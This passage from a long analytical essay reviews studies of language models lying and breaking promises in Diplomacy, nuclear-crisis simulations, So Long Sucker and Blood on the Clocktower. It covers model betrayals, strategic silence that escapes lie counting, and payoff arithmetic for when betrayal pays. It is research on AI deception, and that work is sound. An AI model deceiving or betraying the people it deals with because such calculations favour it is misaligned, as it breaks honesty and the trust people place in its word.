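The experiment also measured only how Mistral-Small labelled another power, not what orders it gave. It might call Turkey "unfriendly" instead of "enemy" and attack it anyway. The trials ended before anyone could discover a lie, so they excluded the main risk of lying. They show that a lie can briefly win a small model's goodwill, but not that the liar would go on to capture more centres.

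### Kimi-K2 as bully and victim

Duffy and colleagues describe two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. In the first, it played France against a Devstral-Small Italy:

1. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2 ordered Italy to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, it would send a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. The alternative was "war with a French boot on your throat".
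2. Italy did everything it asked.
3. In spring 1908, Kimi-K2 used the army in Tuscany to invade Rome. Its diary noted that the army was in position to threaten Italy, but didn't mention the agreement in the passage that the researchers quote.

This was a betrayal, but not necessarily a lie, because Kimi-K2 may not have planned the attack when it made the deal. The diary entry shows only what it was thinking when it attacked, three turns after the offer. Italy's mistake was to accept a French army next to Rome and Venice in exchange for a promise. A more cautious Italy would have kept enough units nearby to defend both.

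In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. In autumn 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 could still have defended itself, but it gave way. o3 took Constantinople and then moved against Ankara. Kimi-K2 kept pleading for cooperation until it lost its last centre in 1905. At the end, o3 asked it to disband its last fleet, and promised to give it an honourable exit and leave it alone in future games. Kimi-K2 agreed, asked o3 to keep its word, and gave it information about Italy's plans.

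Two games are too few to establish Duffy and colleagues' conclusion that Kimi-K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. Kimi-K2 played a powerful France in one game and an endangered Turkey in the other, so it may have been responding to its position on the board. The published instructions also identify opponents only by country, so Kimi-K2 would have had to infer from Russia's play that it faced a stronger model.

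The second game does show that a model can break many promises and still be easy to deceive. Kimi-K2 had the highest broken-promise rate of the four models, yet it gave up a home centre for a ceasefire that o3 ignored on the next turn. It was as credulous in that game as Claude was in accepting o3's offer of an impossible draw.

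## Lying and playing strength among the models of 2026

*Democratizing Diplomacy* included no Claude models in its count of broken promises. In late September 2026, an X user called sensho posted a chart that seemed to fill this gap and to reverse the pattern from 2025. According to the post, Claude models lie and betray in Diplomacy more than any other family of models, and models that lie more also play better, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The post also claimed that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, is by far the strongest player and doesn't need to lie.

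None of this is verified. The only copy of the post found so far is an aggregator's, and no matching published benchmark has been found. It isn't clear who ran the games, how many they ran, what they counted as a lie or what the figures were, so the chart is not yet evidence of anything. Better-documented work is relevant to parts of it. Even a flawless version of the chart, though, could not show that lying helps.

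### Is Claude a liar or an honest loser?

In 2025, Every portrayed Claude Opus 4 as too truthful and peaceful to win. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, behaved very differently in another game. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers, each run by a language model. On every turn, each model publicly signalled its intended action, then chose an action that could be quite different.

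*Quand nos IA simulent une crise nucléaire, elles mentent, bluffent*, a French report from Tom's Guide, covers 21 games in which Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played out simulated nuclear crises. Sonnet 4 won every game it played without a time limit. It did what it signaled while the stakes were low, then betrayed the trust it had built once nuclear weapons came into play. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) repeats a description of Claude as a "calculating hawk".

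If the three models played equally often, each played 14 games, only some of them without a time limit, so the perfect record rests on very few games. Tom's Guide also credits Sonnet 4's wins to relentless escalation, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. And with only two players, a betrayed player has nobody to warn or ally with. The result is weak evidence about whether betrayal helps in Diplomacy, but it does suggest that the Claude model that played honestly and lost in one set of games in 2025 doesn't represent all Claude models.

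Model families may be the wrong unit of comparison. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent in each group knows about a "death room" and the others don't. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest rate of honest behaviour. When GPT-5.6 Luna was honest, it most often steered the others away from the room without saying why (27% of all its runs). Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that often mixed honesty and deception in the same run (24%). The paper concludes that such behaviour seems specific to individual models, so an average for "Claude" or "GPT" would depend heavily on which models it included.

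A single model's lying rate depends on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, the same model was perfectly honest in one game and broke nearly all its commitments in another. Even a careful chart of lying in Diplomacy would therefore describe only how the models behave in that game under one set of instructions.

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists playing results for 15 models, most of them from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 57%. If that is right, a later Claude model played about as well as o3, which stood out in Every's tournament. But CodeSOTA, which sells test environments, compiled the list from other people's results. It doesn't explain what the percentages measure, how many games they are based on, or how often any model lied.

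No independent Diplomacy result for GPT-6 Astra has turned up either, but it reportedly does well in another game that depends heavily on lying. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a good team tries to find and execute the leader of a secret evil team. According to Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, Astra came first after 386 games, 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with that lead should take about 92% of the points against the weaker player.

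A model's team determines whether it has to deceive, so Astra's lead doesn't show that it prefers to lie. The lead may not show that Astra lies well either, because a model also gains rating points by detecting other players' lies. But Astra can probably deceive when a game requires it, so if it does win at Diplomacy with few lies, inability is an unlikely explanation.

### Who gained in the Carnegie Mellon experiments

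*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, is the broadest recent study of how language-model agents lie and break promises. It studies them in one-shot games, repeated games and a simulation in which agents gather scarce resources, but not in Diplomacy. The chapters on one-shot and repeated games cover the same material as *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *When Agents Lie*.

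In the repeated games, when different models played in one group, some treated public announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty and commit nobody. This mismatch produced payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, and they didn't narrow when the model in the minority spoke last, after hearing everyone else.

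The models that lost were presumably the ones that took announcements seriously, so trusting too easily would again have hurt performance. Strikingly, the losing side also failed to adapt within ten rounds. A Diplomacy player that keeps trusting a neighbour for ten turns has usually lost several centres by then.

The resource simulation shows how counting lies can miss deception. Its agents had no set moment for making announcements and could write what they liked. The deception they planned in advance took the form of strategic silence, and Shi points out that a method that classifies messages one by one can't detect this. In Diplomacy, a model could plan an attack on Munich, talk to Germany only about the North Sea, and record a lying rate of zero. The figure would be correct, since silence isn't a lie, but "the strongest player doesn't need to lie" would then mean that the player is good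 at keeping its plans to itself, and its neighbours would have no more reason to trust it.

### Why a correlation across models cannot settle the question

Suppose someone published the full data behind a chart like sensho's, and the models that lied most had the highest ratings. That could happen even if lying added nothing to a model's rating. In an invented example with five models, each step up in capability adds 100 rating points, because the model plans better. It also adds 5 percentage points to the model's lying rate, perhaps because a more capable model is better at keeping a false story consistent.

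| Capability | Lying rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,100 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 15% | 1,300 |
| 4 | 20% | 1,400 |
| 5 | 25% | 1,500 |

The correlation between lying and rating is perfect, with each extra percentage point of lying going with 20 more rating points. But the weakest model would stay at 1,100 even if it lied as often as the strongest, which is rated 400 points higher.

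More generally, let b be the rating points that a step of capability adds when lying stays the same, f the percentage points of lying that come with that step, and d the rating points that one percentage point of lying adds by itself. The slope on the chart is then

d + b / f.

In the example this is 0 + 100/5 = 20. But very different values produce the same slope:

| Effect of lying | d | b | f | Slope on the chart |
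|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmful | −5 | 125 | 5 | 20 |
| The whole source of the advantage | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

In the second row, the models that lie most would still appear at the top of the chart, even though every model would do better if it stopped lying. The strongest would gain 125 points.

The standard way to separate the effect of lying from that of capability is to compare equally capable models, but this example contains no such pair. Real models are less neatly ordered, but even a close match such as Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can differ in more than honesty. General capability tests don't solve the problem, because a model can be good at mathematics and poor at writing support orders.

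Success can also change how much a model lies. A winning power has more neighbours, makes more promises and finds more of them inconvenient to keep. A losing power may lie out of desperation, and Shi found that deception in the resource simulation was more closely related to scarcity than to whether the agents' goals conflicted. The best players could therefore have either the highest or the lowest lying rates, depending on which tendency is stronger, even if no lie ever changed the result of a game.

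The supposed exception for GPT models could easily come from a single model. If four hypothetical GPT models lied in 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of their messages and had ratings of 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400, the correlation between lying and rating would be perfect. Adding an Astra that lied in 5% of its messages and had a rating of 1,800 would lower the correlation to about −0.1. The claims that lying doesn't go with strength among GPT models and that Astra is strongest without lying may therefore be the same observation.

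The small number of models makes this worse. With five unrelated models, a correlation above 0.88 or below −0.88 would appear by chance about one time in twenty. Models from one company share much of their training, so they provide even less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

Astra's success would also not show that honesty helps a player win. A player that is far better than its opponents may win whether it lies or not. Astra might win more often if it lied more, or the few lies it tells might be losing it games. Comparing Astra with weaker models can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing it with itself under a different instruction could.

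### A test that could settle it

DeepMind's researchers made that kind of comparison in 2022, with programs that couldn't talk. A version for language models might run like this:

1. Take one model and write two sets of instructions that are identical except for one passage. The passage forbids the model to say anything it believes to be false. It must also carry out every promise, unless it has told the other player beforehand that the promise no longer holds.
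2. Have both versions play each of the seven countries equally often, against the same six opponents with the same settings. The opponents don't know which version they face and remember nothing from earlier games.
3. Record the private plan, messages and orders for every turn, and check how often each version lied or broke a promise.
4. Compare the results of all the games played under one set of instructions with all those played under the other.

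The honest version must remain free to attack and to end alliances openly, or the test would measure peacefulness. *So Long Sucker* is a post about four models playing a game that nobody can win without betraying an ally. A commenter pointed out that a player could be open even about betrayal, by telling its partner in advance how likely it is to turn on them. An instruction to keep promises may still make a model timid, so experimenters should also count attacks, and perhaps add a third version that is reminded of everything an honest player may do.

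The version instructed to be honest will still break its word in some games. Discarding those games would bring back the old problem, because if the model slips mostly when it is losing badly, leaving them out removes its worst results and makes honesty look better than it is. If the two versions lie equally often, the instruction has failed and the experiment can't show how lying affects play.

Whether deception helps will also depend on the opponents. Devstral-Small might act on anything it is told, while stronger models might compare each promise with past orders and stop helping a player that breaks its promises. The test would need at least one group of each kind.

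If the honest version of a model won 14% of its games and the unrestricted version won 20%, experimenters would need about 600 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each model played 20 games in the 2025 benchmark. Blanco reports that Patel spent $20,000 on his 386 games, or about $52 each. At that price, 1,200 games would cost about $62,000. A game of Diplomacy might cost more or less, and counting supply centres instead of wins would reduce the number of games needed, but an AI company or a funded research group could easily afford that sum.

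No published run of this test has turned up. The closest existing set-up is Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an ongoing online league in which Claude plays all seven countries. Entrants all use the same model and supply only a prompt. Players write one public message and up to six private letters before each movement phase, and they know each other only by country. They can also attach pledges that a computer can check, such as keeping the peace, staying out of a province or supporting someone's unit. If a player breaks a pledge, the league records a stab and marks it on the map.

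Prompts seem to matter a great deal in Softmax's league. Around its 475th round, the seven entrants' ratings ran from 850 to 1,158, although some of that spread may be luck. Anyone could enter two prompts that differ only in a line about keeping promises and see which gets the higher rating. But the league table doesn't show how often each entrant betrays its allies, and the field changes as people submit new prompts, so a proper comparison would need separate games with fixed opponents and someone to check the letters for lies.

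## How game length and scoring change what a betrayal is worth

Even a careful comparison between honest and deceptive versions of one model would apply only to the kind of game they played. A betrayal that is a good move when the game is about to end can be a bad one when there are game years left to play. Scoring matters as much. In the example below, a player should betray its ally for any chance of success under one scoring rule, but only if success is almost certain under another.

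### A known last year and an uncertain one

Suppose France and Germany are allies, and the alliance will gain France one supply centre in each later year it lasts. Germany has left three centres open, but only for this year. If France takes them, it gains three centres at once but loses the alliance for good.

If both players know when the game will end, France can decide whether to betray the other player just by counting the years left. With five years left after this one, keeping its word is worth five centres and betrayal is worth three. With two years left, keeping its word is worth only two. Betrayal is therefore worth more once fewer than three years remain.

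If Germany's centres stay open to attack every year, France can do better by waiting. It can gain a centre a year from the alliance and attack in the last year, when Germany has no time to retaliate. DeepMind's Learned Deviator behaved similarly, keeping almost every agreement and breaking one late in the game.

But Germany can work this out too, and may have the same opportunity against France. Game theorists analyse such situations by backward induction, which starts from the last year and reasons back to the first:

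1. In the last year, neither ally can lose anything later by attacking, so both attack.
2. In the year before, each knows that the other will attack next year whatever happens now. Loyalty this year would earn nothing later, so both attack now.
3. The same reasoning then applies to the year before that, and so on back to the first year.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that when players repeatedly choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help someone else, and everyone knows the number of rounds, the only equilibrium that holds at every stage is never to help.

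Alliances can still make sense in a Diplomacy game with a known end, although this reasoning, taken literally, would rule them out. France and Germany need each other against five other powers, and if they fight from the first year, their neighbours will probably eliminate them both. People also don't reason all the way back from the end. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people in repeated games with a fixed end cooperate less as the game goes on, but 10% to 20% of their choices are typically still cooperative in the final round. A more realistic prediction is that players who anticipate betrayal will attack some years earlier. If France expects Germany to attack with two years left, it should consider attacking with three left.

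Now suppose nobody knows the last year, and after each year the game continues with probability d. The expected number of further years is

d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d).

France should keep faith if it can expect at least three more centres from the alliance, which requires *d* to be at least 0.75. At *d* = 0.8 it can expect four, and at *d* = 0.5 only one. More generally, if a betrayal gains *g* centres and ends an alliance that yields *a* centres per year, a player should keep faith when *d* is at least *g* / (*g* + *a*).

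Backward induction doesn't work here because there is no last year to start from. An alliance can last if each side would end it after a betrayal, though one may not form.

Ordinary Diplomacy without a time limit is between these cases. The game ends when someone reaches 18 centres, so the chance of another year falls as the leader gets close. A power whose neighbour holds 16 centres shouldn't expect many more years from any alliance. The calculation leaves out the military effects of a betrayal. Each captured centre supports a unit that can capture more, and each lost centre makes it harder for the victim to retaliate. Both effects make betrayal more attractive than it looks from the centre count alone.

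In the August 2025 benchmark, Duffy and colleagues told their models in the board description that the game would end in 1925, so a model could have planned a late betrayal from the first turn. The paper mentions "sophisticated betrayal timing", but it doesn't report broken promises by year, so we can't tell whether models broke more of them as 1925 approached.

### How language models respond to the end of a game

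The clearest test of game length comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), in which models repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler game than Diplomacy. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets nothing.

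Against a partner who never forgives, defecting gains two points now and loses two points in every later round. By the same calculation as before, cooperating scores at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and told the models the chance. A player trying to maximize its own score should therefore usually cooperate when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, and defect when it is 75%.

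Each of these tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and ten simple programs. One program, tit for tat, begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and then successful players gained copies at the expense of unsuccessful ones.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT-4o mini |
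|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini's trusting style worked well enough in long matches. In short ones, Gemini switched to defecting, but GPT-4o mini did not and had disappeared by the third phase. Apart from Gemini, the only survivor was a version of tit for tat that begins by defecting.

The models' written reasons suggest why they differed. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini mentioned the figure but cooperated anyway to build trust. Gemini almost always defected in that tournament. In a rare case where it argued for cooperating, it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as about four rounds instead of 1.33.

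This is good evidence that the length of a game can decide whether a cooperative player survives. But the players couldn't send messages, so they couldn't make promises or lie to each other. Three-quarters of the matches in the harshest tournament lasted a single round, which was too short to build or betray an alliance. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old.

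Newer models vary in how they treat a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models in ten-round games. Some defected in the final round, when nobody could punish them, while others still cooperated most of the time. The cooperative models' reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, so they may value cooperation for its own sake. The paper acknowledges that they may instead just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

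*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found a similar gap in a mid-sized model. The model cooperated more when told the probability of another round than when told which round was last, but it didn't reason backward from the last round. Smaller models made the same choice in both cases. A model that doesn't reason backward might keep its promises in 1925 only because it didn't account for the game ending.

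Cooperation should be easier to sustain when players don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They knew the current round number but not the total. They cooperated about 90% of the time or more through the last round. An earlier version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the prediction applies only if players know when the game ends.

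A deadline can also change how a seemingly restrained model behaves. In the simulated nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 held back when there was no deadline. With a fixed deadline and defeat approaching, it escalated sharply, in one game to strategic nuclear war. Escalation isn't the same as breaking a promise, but a model that seems loyal in Diplomacy games without a time limit might also behave very differently in 1924 of a game that ends in 1925.

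Diplomacy organisers could easily test how a game's end date affects betrayal. They could run the same players on the same map with a known end in 1908, a known end in 1925, and a random chance of ending each winter, then compare how often players broke promises in each year.

### Short and long games of So Long Sucker

A set of games from January 2026 seems at first to show that deception works better in longer games. The models played So Long Sucker, the game mentioned earlier in which betrayal is unavoidable. Four players take turns putting coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips must get help from another player or be eliminated. The last player left wins.

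Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 146 games against one another, and copies of Gemini played each other in another 16. Games in which each player started with three, five or seven chips lasted an average of 17, 37 and 55 turns, respectively. According to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, GPT-OSS won 67% of the shortest games but 10% of the longest, while Gemini's win rate rose from 9% to 90%.

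These figures exaggerate the change because they compare short games played in silence with long games in which the models could talk. The full results, in Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, separate the two:

| Starting chips | Could the models talk? | Gemini | GPT-OSS | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 9.3% | 67.4% | 18.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | Yes | 34.9% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
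| 7 | No | 70.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 7 | Yes | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the silent games, GPT-OSS led when the game was short and Gemini led when it was long. In the talking games, the two were about level in short games, and Gemini was far ahead in long ones. A later article under the same title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, compares only silent games and reports the smaller changes, from 67% to 20% for GPT-OSS and from 9% to 70% for Gemini.

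Gemini manipulated other players by offering to hold their chips in an "alliance bank", saying it would return them later, and then announcing that the bank had closed. From short to long games, its win rate rose by about 61 percentage points in silent games and by 55 points in talking games. The articles attribute Gemini's success in long games to manipulation that builds up over time, but if that were the main reason, the rise should have been much larger in the talking games.

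More chips make the game harder as well as longer, because players have more piles to follow, more possible captures and more chances to make a mistake. A model that plans well and keeps track of the board should gain from this even if the value of a betrayal doesn't change. The games therefore can't show whether Gemini benefited from the extra time or from the extra complexity. In Diplomacy, by contrast, organisers can change the year a game ends without changing the map or the number of starting units.

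The evidence is thin in other ways too. *SLS-Bench v1*, a ranking based on these games, calls its data "opportunistic" because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same conditions, and it lists only ten seven-chip games. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from four wins in 43 silent games to seven wins in ten, but it could easily explain the difference between 70% and 90%.

Lying also did not often bring success by itself. Apart Research counted 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted what it told others. Gemini accounted for 41 of them and Kimi K2 for 38, yet Kimi K2 never won more than about one game in six in any of the four settings. Oddly, nine of the cases belong to GPT-OSS, which supposedly never wrote down any private thoughts. When the game opened to the public, Gemini won only 3.7% of the time against people, so its success may have depended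 more on whom it played than on how long the games lasted.

### One betrayal under five scoring rules

A single example position can isolate the effect of scoring. France, Germany and Turkey are the only powers left. France and Germany are allied against Turkey, and if both keep to their alliance, they will eliminate it and finish with 17 centres each. If France betrays Germany instead, it has probability p of reaching 18 centres and winning outright. Otherwise, Germany and Turkey join forces in time to stop it, and the game ends in a three-way draw with 9 centres for France, 13 for Germany and 12 for Turkey.

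Call France's score L if it stays loyal, S if it wins alone and D if the betrayal fails. Betrayal earns p × S + (1 − p) × D on average, which is more than L when

p > (L − D) / (S − D).

If players share draws equally, as under the 2008 rulebook, France gets half a win if it stays loyal to Germany and a third of a win if it betrays Germany and fails. It should betray Germany if p, the chance that doing so wins the game outright, is above (1/2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or 0.25.

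Cicero's league scored each player by dividing the square of their centre count by the sum of all the players' squares. Loyalty still earns half, because the two allies are equal. A failed betrayal earns 9² / (9² + 13² + 12²) = 81/394, or about 0.21, because France is the smallest of the three. The chance of success above which betrayal earns more than loyalty on average rises to 0.37.

The Game Score from the August 2025 benchmark rewards survival, centres and an early win. If France stays loyal until 1925, it earns 25 points for survival and 17 for centres, a total of 42. If it betrays its ally and fails, it earns 25 + 9 = 34. If the betrayal succeeds and France wins in 1915, it earns 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Betrayal therefore has a higher expected score than loyalty when its chance of success is above 8/19, or about 0.42.

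| Scoring rule | Loyalty (L) | Failed betrayal (D) | Solo win (S) | Betrayal pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a solo win counts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draws shared equally | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Draws shared by squares of centres | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2025 Game Score | 42 | 34 | 53 | 0.42 |
| Centres held at the end | 17 | 9 | 18 | 0.89 |

The board, the players and the chance of success are the same in every row. If the betrayal has a 30% chance of success, France should betray Germany under the first two rules and stay loyal under the other three. When only solo wins count, a draw is worth no more than elimination, so France loses nothing if the betrayal fails. When centres count, France risks eight centres to gain one.

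Other rules fall in between, such as those of Softmax's league, which gives the win to a power that reaches 18 centres and otherwise scores players by their share of the centres when time runs out. If an outright win is worth the whole prize, the threshold in this position is about 0.32.

The figures would change in another position. If a failed betrayal left France with 15 centres instead of 9, for example, France would risk much less under any rule that counts centres. The figures also describe what a self-interested player should do, not what a language model will do.

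Scoring also affects how much a player loses by being honest. An honest France may still attack Germany, but it has to end the alliance openly first, and the warning lowers its chances. Suppose a surprise attack would succeed 30% of the time and an announced one 15%, with the same result if either fails. When only solo wins count, France should attack either way, and honesty halves its chance of winning. When players share draws equally, a surprise attack is worth 0.53 of a win, an announced attack 0.43, and keeping the alliance 0.50. An honest France would therefore keep the alliance, giving up only 0.03 of a win. Under the other three rules, even a surprise attack is worth less than loyalty, so France loses nothing by being honest.

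A tournament that counts only solo wins is thus particularly hard on an honest player. Every's June 2025 tournament worked this way: the first power to own 18 centres won, and the instructions ruled out draws. Claude tended to seek draws, which would have earned it something under most other rules, whether or not it was also too honest.

Welfare Diplomacy changes the value of a betrayal more, because players earn points for centres they don't use to support units. The last year is the safest time for a betrayal in standard Diplomacy, but a betrayal then would earn very little in Welfare Diplomacy. The best time to attack is earlier, while enough winters remain to profit from the captured centres. This scoring reduces the reward for betrayal but doesn't remove it, as Mukobi and colleagues showed with the exploiters they built.

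### Told to win, graded on surviving

In the August 2025 benchmark, Duffy and colleagues instructed the models to accept nothing short of 18 centres, as in the first row of the table, but graded them by the Game Score, in the fourth row. The published instructions don't mention the Game Score.

Suppose a model playing France reaches the position above and has a 10% chance of winning by betraying Germany. Its instructions treat a draw as worthless, so it should betray. Its expected Game Score would then be 0.1 × 53 + 0.9 × 34 = 35.9, compared with 42 for staying loyal. A model that ignored its instructions and stayed loyal would therefore look stronger, with an expected score about six points higher. That is roughly the difference between o3 and Qwen3-235B in the benchmark.

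The average score also doesn't show how a model got its points. A model that always survives to 1925 with 16 centres scores 41 and never wins. A model that wins half its games in 1915 and survives the other half with four centres also averages 41, but it is far better at the goal both were given. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores but very different broken-promise rates, could differ in this way. The published averages don't show whether they do, but a count of each model's solo wins would help.

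The Game Score also changes the value of a betrayal as the game goes on, because the bonus for winning shrinks every year. In the same position, the threshold would rise from 0.42 to 0.57 if the win came in 1920, and to 0.80 if it came in 1924. A late betrayal is safer because the victim has less time to retaliate, but the smaller bonus makes it less rewarding. A model told only to reach 18 centres would account for the first effect but not the second.

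Duffy and colleagues suggest that letting games run beyond 1925 might distinguish the models better. Longer games would also make the score more favourable to betrayal. If games ended in 1940 and France could still win in 1915, its bonus would be 25 points instead of 10, and the threshold would drop from 0.42 to 0.24. A treacherous model could then rise in the ranking without playing any better or breaking any more promises. To compare results across versions, researchers would have to keep the last year fixed, or at least recalculate the old scores, and tell the models how they will be scored.

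## How reputation changes what a betrayal is worth

A player that betrays its ally in the last year of a game faces no retaliation in that game, because the other players have no turns left to respond. The betrayal could still hurt the player if it meets the same opponents again. A bad reputation can make an otherwise profitable betrayal unprofitable, but only if someone learns of the betrayal, remembers it and treats the player differently.

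### Who learns of a betrayal

The victim of a betrayal may remember it, other players in the same game may find out, and players in later games may know what the betrayer did before. Each of these makes the betrayal worth less.

In an earlier example, France could gain three supply centres at once by betraying Germany, or one a year by keeping their alliance. With two years left, betrayal was the better choice, by three centres to two. Now suppose France has an equally valuable alliance with Italy, which Italy would end if it learned of the betrayal. France would then give up four centres over the two years to gain three, so it should keep its word. If France will also meet these players in later games, it would lose even more by betraying Germany. Of the three losses, only the one in later games remains in the last year.

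If France breaks a private promise to Germany, Germany can recognise the betrayal as long as it remembers the promise, because it sees France's orders. Other players see the orders but not the promise. When a French army enters Munich, Italy can't tell whether France broke its word or had told Germany to expect an attack. Germany can complain, but it wants allies against France and might make the same complaint if France had promised nothing. France can deny the accusation or claim that Germany cheated first. A promise made in a message to everyone would remove most of this doubt, but Italy still may not mind the betrayal if the attack leaves other German centres undefended.

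Players in later games need a record that outlasts the game and a name to attach it to. The Diplomacy experiments differed in what they allowed:

| | Could the victim remember? | Could others in the game find out? | Could later opponents know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's agents, 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Every's tournament and the August 2025 benchmark | Yes, from diaries and past orders | Partly, since promises could be private | Probably not |
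| Softmax's league | Yes, at least for pledges | Yes, for pledges, because the map shows stabs | Probably not |

Betrayal was probably less likely to bring retaliation in later games in these tournaments than it is among people who play together regularly, because the benchmark's instructions identified opponents only by country. It is unclear whether the harness cleared the models' diaries between games, but a model that still had an old diary could have known that "France" once betrayed it, but not whether the same model was playing France again. A model might also have read about o3's treachery in its training data, but it could use this only if it knew which country o3 was playing.

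### Why a small chance of honesty can be enough

Reputation seems to have the same problem as an alliance with a known end. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this with a chain store that has branches in many towns. A rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which costs both money. The only reason to start one is to frighten off later rivals. The last town has no later rivals to frighten off, so the chain shares the market there, and by backward induction it does so in every earlier town too.

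Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will always fight. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early on, because giving in even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In their numerical example, a chance of one in a thousand keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) show in a companion paper that the effect can survive even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, provided they aren't sure that the others know it too.

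The same method can be applied to promises. In this invented example, France promises every year to stay out of Germany, and Germany decides whether to leave their border open:

- If Germany guards the border, neither gains anything.
- If Germany leaves it open and France stays out, each gains one point.
- If Germany leaves it open and France attacks, France gains two points and Germany loses one.

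The game lasts ten years. Germany thinks there is a 10% chance that France never breaks its word and a 90% chance that France is an opportunist that does whatever earns it the most points. If France ever attacks, Germany knows that France is an opportunist and guards the border from then on.

In the last year an opportunist will attack, so Germany should leave the border open only if it thinks France is at least 50% likely to be honest. With two years left, an opportunist will sometimes hold back to look honest, so 25% is enough. The threshold halves with each further year, to 12.5% with three years left and 6.25% with four. Germany's estimate of 10% is therefore enough while at least four years remain.

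| Years left, including this one | Chance that Germany leaves the border open | Chance that an opportunist then attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

The last three rows assume that Germany left the border open in every earlier year and France stayed out. With five or more years left, an opportunist would gain one extra point by attacking but lose at least two later. With four left, the later loss equals the immediate gain, so the opportunist attacks some of the time. Germany becomes more confident that France is honest each time France could have attacked and didn't. For example, if France stays out with four years left, Germany's estimate of the probability that France is honest rises from 10% to 12.5%.

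For the first six years, the opportunist behaves exactly like an honest player, so a clean early record gives Germany no evidence about which kind of player its neighbour is. Honest conduct can also be widespread among players who would all eventually cheat, as DeepMind's Learned Deviator did.

The result depends on what players can observe. In the chain-store model, every rival sees what happened in all the earlier towns. Kreps and Wilson show that a single rival with repeated chances to enter would behave the same way, so the victim's own memory can be enough to sustain a reputation. But if France breaks a private promise to Germany, Italy may go on trusting France.

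The example also assumes that every breach is deliberate. With neighbours this strict, one mistaken order would destroy an honest model's reputation for the rest of the game.

### Being known as honest and being known to fight back

The chain store has a reputation for retaliating even when it loses money by doing so, which is different from a reputation for honesty. If Austria knows that Italy is honest, it can believe Italy's promises and plan around them, but it still doesn't know how Italy will respond if Austria takes Venice. If Austria also knows that Italy never retaliates, it knows that any power that can reach Venice can take it without being punished. Italy's honesty makes the attack even safer, because Austria can ask where Italy's armies are going.

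If Italy has a reputation for retaliating, Austria has a reason to leave Venice alone, even if it believes nothing else Italy says. Honesty can also help, because neighbours are more likely to believe an honest player's warning that it will fight for Venice, and that player may then have to fight less often.

Fighting back hurts the player who does it, and in Diplomacy most of the benefit may go to other players. Reputation can change this by rewarding the player who fights back. In Kreps and Wilson's model of a chain store, a price war costs the chain one unit, and the chain gains more than one unit for each rival that stays away. A price war is worthwhile if it keeps away even one later rival.

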